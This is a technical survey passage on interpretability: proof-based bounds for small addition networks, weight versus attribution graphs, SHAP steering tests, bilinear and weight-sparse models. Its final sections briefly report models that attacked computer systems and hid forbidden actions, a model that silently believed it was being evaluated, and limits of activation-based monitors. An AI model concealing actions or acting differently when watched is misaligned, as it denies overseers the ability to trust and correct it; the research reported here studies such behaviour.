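Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting the free parameters that would remain if the structure it assumes were correct. About a billion remained for the proof that runs every input, 16,000 for the proof that checks three numbers at a time, and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter proofs. Shorter proofs therefore left less unexplained. This is partly true by construction, because anything left unexplained has to be checked, which lengthens the proof.

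The accuracy of the bounds is better evidence. Some proofs replace the attention pattern with a single rule, that larger numbers get more attention. For proofs of the same length, the bounds were higher for networks that followed this rule more closely. In one group of proofs, how closely the networks followed the rule explained 41% of the variation in the bounds. A loose bound can thus reveal that an interpretation is unfaithful, without deleting parts of an input or choosing what should replace them.

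Small approximation errors are the main obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and tried to bound the effect of the rest. The table shows the largest difference that the rest could make between two scores for the same query, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Calculation | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Actual value | 2.0 |
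| Bound from the norm of the multiplied matrices | 11.8 |
| Bound from the product of the four norms | 46.8 |

The product of norms is 23 times too large, for the same reason as in the two-unit network. The network divides these scores by √32 before using them, which reduces the bound from 46.8 to 8.3. The scores of two neighbouring numbers differ by about 1.2 on this scale, so the bound cannot rule out that the network attends more to a number six below the largest than to the largest itself. The actual error is 0.35, which is too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers.

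Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not accumulate. The errors may be noise that mostly cancels, but a worst-case proof cannot assume this cancellation.

### Addition as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues applied the same approach to modular addition with ReLUs. Earlier studies of the Pizza algorithm had run the hidden layer on every input to establish what it does. Yip and colleagues wanted to explain how the layer does this and to prove a bound from the weights alone.

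They trained 151 networks with p = 59 and 512 hidden units. In the one they studied most closely, nearly every unit had one main frequency, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase φ. The phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units of one frequency therefore approximates an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(k(a + b - c))

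The integral runs from -π to π, and k here includes the factor 2π/p. The right-hand side is the wave the network needs, which peaks at c = a + b.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value, ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and treated the linear part separately. The curve for the absolute value has a slope of at most 2, so its height at any point differs from the rectangle's by at most twice the distance to the point where the unit samples the curve. Adding these limits gives a bound for all 3,481 pairs of numbers in time proportional to the number of units.

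| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound below 1 is somewhat useful, since an error of 1 would be as large as the quantity itself, but these bounds are still 11 to 16 times the actual errors. They don't account for rectangles that are too high in one place partly offsetting those that are too low in another.

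The explanation fit some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Within these 100, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies. The median bound for those frequencies was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a simpler bound.

The Pizza algorithm also doesn't fully describe these networks. In the main network, the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in the logits, but the Clock formula explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced this gap to a weaker second wave in most units, with twice the main frequency. The second wave raises the correct answer's logit when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

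### Bounds that use only layer norms

The proof for modular addition uses a Lipschitz constant of 2, which bounds the slope of a known curve, not of the whole network. The proof also uses the match between each unit's input and output phases, which a product of layer norms does not take into account.

Even an exact local Lipschitz bound would not help to establish that the network adds correctly. Such a bound certifies a radius around an input within which the network's answer stays the same. In Gromov's encoding, changing one of the numbers being added moves a 1 to a different position, a distance of √2. A radius smaller than √2 therefore covers no other addition problem, and a larger one would prove that the network makes mistakes, because changing one number should always change the answer.

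Writing these proofs by hand is slow, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them for language models. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of features. If ε is the error in this description at one layer, the error at the next layer is at most

K × ε + new error

where K is that layer's Lipschitz constant. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 at every layer, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds for individual hidden layers, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to prove anything about its performance.

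## Weight-based and prompt-based explanations of language models

Researchers have worked out the whole algorithm of small addition networks from their weights. Language models are too large for this, but researchers can still map them partially. An attribution graph traces how a model produced its output for one prompt, through features that a surrogate model has learned. A weight graph links the same features by the strength of their connections, independently of any prompt. Comparing the two graphs shows how far an explanation of one prompt applies to others.

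### Features and the links between them

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. A single hidden unit in an MLP layer often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a surrogate called a transcoder to imitate the layer. The transcoder has many more hidden units, known as features, but only a few are active on any one token, which usually makes each feature easier to describe.

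Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which is what it adds to the model's internal state. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the basic formula for how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (d_earlier · e_later)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the product of the two vectors depends only on the weights. A weight graph uses this product alone, while an attribution graph uses the whole contribution.

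The links from the hidden units of the two-unit network to its output work in the same way.

| Link | Weight | Contribution at (1, 1) | Contribution at (0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 to output | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Unit 2 to output | -1 | -1 | 0 |

The weight graph contains both links, but the attribution graph for the input (0.5, 0.25) contains only the first, because unit 2 is inactive for that input. Someone who saw only the attribution graph would conclude that the network adds its inputs, and would not discover that its output stops increasing at 1.

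In a language model, information may also pass from an earlier feature to a later one through attention and normalisation. Attribution graphs include these routes by freezing the nonlinear steps, a method also used to compute Golden's matrices.

### "The team completed all"

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the two kinds of graph for a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The feature responds to variants of the word "all", and the prompt was "The team completed all".

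Three links appeared in both graphs:

- from a feature in layer 18 to the layer-20 feature
- from a feature in layer 16 to the layer-20 feature
- from a feature in layer 0 to the layer-18 feature

Links from the words before "all" appeared only in the attribution graph, because they depend on what those words are.

The layer-18 feature also responds to "all". In the attribution graph, the embedding of "all" adds 60.67 to the value that activates this feature, and the layer-0 feature adds 8.39, so the embedding contributes about seven times as much. With everything frozen at its values for this prompt, the activating value would be 60.67 lower without the embedding's contribution. These numbers are not percentages or logits, so they do not measure how much "all" affected the model's next word.

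The weights give a consistent picture of the layer-18 feature, whose most strongly connected tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". They are misleading for the layer-20 feature, whose strongest connections are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. In the attribution graph, the largest contributions to the layer-20 feature come from the embedding of "all" (+8.91) and the layer-18 feature (+8.03). The two graphs may differ because the weight graph includes only direct connections from token embeddings, while the attribution graph also includes routes through attention.

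Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that "all" activates the layer-18 feature, which then activates the layer-20 feature. This is plausible but incomplete, because slightly more of the layer-20 feature's input comes from the word than from the layer-18 feature. The comparison also covers only one prompt, and they acknowledge that the shared links may not appear in every context that contains "all".

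### Interference

Some strong connections in a weight graph, which researchers call interference, have no effect on the model's behaviour. A connection matters only if the earlier feature is active and the later one is active or close to it. If two features never occur together, training creates no pressure to weaken the connection between them, however strong it is.

The two-unit network can have a similar problem. If all its training examples had a sum below 1, unit 2 would never be active, and the slope of the output with respect to that unit's output weight would always be zero. The weight could be -1 or -300 without changing the output on any training example, so gradient descent would never correct it.

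Interference is hard to avoid in a language model because its features share a limited space. The transcoders for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 features per layer, but the model's internal state at each token has only 2,304 numbers. The feature vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and most pairs of features have some connection by accident.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues try to filter out these accidents by keeping only links more than three standard deviations from the average. This filter cannot remove all of them. If the strengths followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,000 features in each earlier layer would have links above the upper cutoff by chance. For example, one feature in layer 21 responds to insects that live on plants, yet one of its strongest links comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

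The WeightLens method therefore runs the model on each token that the weights suggest, one at a time, and keeps those that activate the feature. It found a description that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, but only 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B, which are newer models.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed another remedy, which adjusts the strength of each connection according to how often its two features are active together in a dataset. This weakens connections between features that are never active together. According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, however, the adjusted strengths often differ greatly from the original ones. They also depend on the choice of dataset, so the result no longer comes from the weights alone.

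### What each kind of graph misses

A model's weights alone are not enough to determine which tokens it will attend to. An earlier token's contribution through an attention head, one of the parallel units of an attention layer, is again the product of two factors. One is the attention weight, which depends on both the earlier token and the current one. The other is the amount of relevant information the earlier token carries, which depends on its embedding and on everything previous layers have added to it. The head's weights determine how to calculate both factors, but the calculation requires a prompt.

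For example, the tokens that activate one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B seem to have little in common. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced the attention links, they found that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned, often after words such as "the", "this" or "former". No list of tokens could describe the feature, because the same word activates it in one sentence and not in another.

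The single-token check can also reject a real connection. For example, a feature in layer 3 responds to code for drawing graphs and has a strong link from a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", but these words alone do not activate it. The link may be interference, or it may work only within code, and the weights do not determine which.

An attribution graph describes one prompt and may not apply to the next. To see how much the graphs vary, Golimblevskaia and colleagues collected up to 100 texts that activated each feature and grouped them by which earlier features and attention links contributed to the activation. Features averaged 4.5 groups in layer 7, compared with 1.05 in layer 0. A single graph would thus show only one of several ways to activate a typical layer-7 feature. The number of groups depends partly on the clustering settings, so it is not an exact count of mechanisms.

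### A steering test of attribution scores

Researchers can test a graph or a score by changing a feature and measuring the effect on the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) did this for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The features came from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it describes the model's internal state at one point instead of imitating a layer.

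The test had four steps:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the features whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. It was right 76.1% of the time.
2. Use SHAP and Integrated Gradients to score how much each feature contributes to the probe's output, and average the scores over 2,000 sentences.
3. Steer the language model by increasing one feature at the last token, and measure the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
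4. Calculate the rank correlation between the scores and these changes for 116 features that the probe uses and that are active in at least 5% of sentences.

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | -0.054 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The attribution scores were weakly related to the size of the effect and unrelated to its direction. The probe's weights, which are the same for every sentence, were related to the direction but not the size. Correlations of 0.096 and -0.054 are not significantly different from zero.

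SHAP and Integrated Gradients share a row because they are identical for a linear probe. Both multiply a feature's weight by the difference between its activation and a baseline, which here was the average over 100 training sentences. Averaging the scores over many sentences gives

average score = weight × (average activation - baseline activation)

This formula may explain why the scores failed to predict direction. Both averages come from random samples of the same collection of sentences, so they should be nearly equal, and chance largely determines which is higher. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50. If the baseline sample averages 0.52, the score is -0.04, and if it averages 0.48, the score is +0.04. The weight, which describes what happens when the feature increases, is positive in both cases.

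The correlation with size may also arise simply because features with large activations tend to differ more between samples by chance, and because Xie and Al-Moubayed increased these features by larger amounts.

Scores calculated for individual sentences did somewhat better than averaged scores. In a separate test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero one at a time. The correlation with direction averaged 0.144 for the individual scores and -0.311 for the averaged scores. They conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

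Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. Adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" changed the activation of some features. SHAP ranked a changed feature above a randomly chosen one 79.2% of the time. When they instead deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the figure was 52.0%, close to chance. The language model's logits still moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

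Agreement between methods did not indicate that they were accurate. When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were no longer identical. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other but only 0.28 each with the size of the steering effects, and neither method predicted the direction of those effects.

The result for the probe's weights supports weight-based explanations only indirectly, because these weights belong to a separate classifier, not to GPT-2. The scores also explain the probe, while steering tests GPT-2, and a feature could matter to one but not the other. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and measures sentiment with a single pair of words. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, no individual correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

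### Bilinear layers

Developers can also build models whose weights are easier to read. A bilinear layer works like the gates in Llama 3 but leaves out the Swish function, so it just multiplies two transformed copies of the input, a × b. Each output y_k is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which a single matrix B_k describes exactly:

y_k = Σ_i Σ_j B_k(i, j) × x_i × x_j

The activation functions don't change with the input, so the same matrix applies to every input. Gromov's addition network is a special case in which the two copies are equal.

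A matrix of this kind can be split into eigenvectors, each of which contributes the square of one weighted sum of the inputs. The function x1·x2, for example, becomes

x1·x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² - ¼(x1 - x2)²

With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives this function and the two-unit network the same attributions at (1, 1), but the matrix shows that the product needs both inputs.

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that a few eigenvectors often describe most of what an output responds to, both in image classifiers and in small language models. They also used the weights alone to design changes to images that misled a classifier. Bilinear layers performed nearly as well as ordinary gated layers.

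The main drawback is the size of the description. With the 3,072-number embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B, the matrix for each output would have about 9.4 million entries. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, which a matrix can no longer describe. Attention between the layers still depends on the prompt, so bilinear layers make only parts of a language model readable.

### Weight-sparse transformers

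Weight-sparse transformers instead have few connections, because training forces most of their weights to zero. The remaining weights often form small circuits that people can follow. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single remaining weight has an identifiable role across all of a model's training text.

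They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a program, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program was true:

recovery = 1 - (loss with weight partly restored - original loss) / (loss with weight removed - original loss)

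For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the program is true lowers the loss to 2.001. The program then recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the program is false should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the effect and the second at most 25%. The program also had to be false for at least half the text, since a program that is always true would recover everything.

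The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the program | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

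The two story models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Between them, sparsity raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. Among weights whose removal had a large effect, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. One unit in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, several of which matter for numbers with a particular digit count.

Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the programs could not express, because nearly all the programs used only two or three neighbouring tokens. The percentages also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, although the sparse models always did better than the dense ones.

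A program that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. For example, it can show that a weight matters at "import" without showing what the weight adds to the prediction there.

Sparsity also reduces capability. About 99% of the code model's weights are zero, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say such models retain only some ability to model language. Both sparse models are small and limited to narrow kinds of text. The approach cannot explain an existing dense model, because training a sparse replacement produces a different model.

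### The difficulty of a complete account

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and gave this as background to Anthropic's change of priorities. The change also has practical reasons. Investigators need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

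Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions about where to spend effort do not prove that a complete account is impossible. Cammarata is more optimistic, and estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting their positive and negative sides separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

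Anthropic's researchers have made more progress translating a model's internal state into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from that description. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

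Good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activation, but the words may not mean what a reader takes them to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
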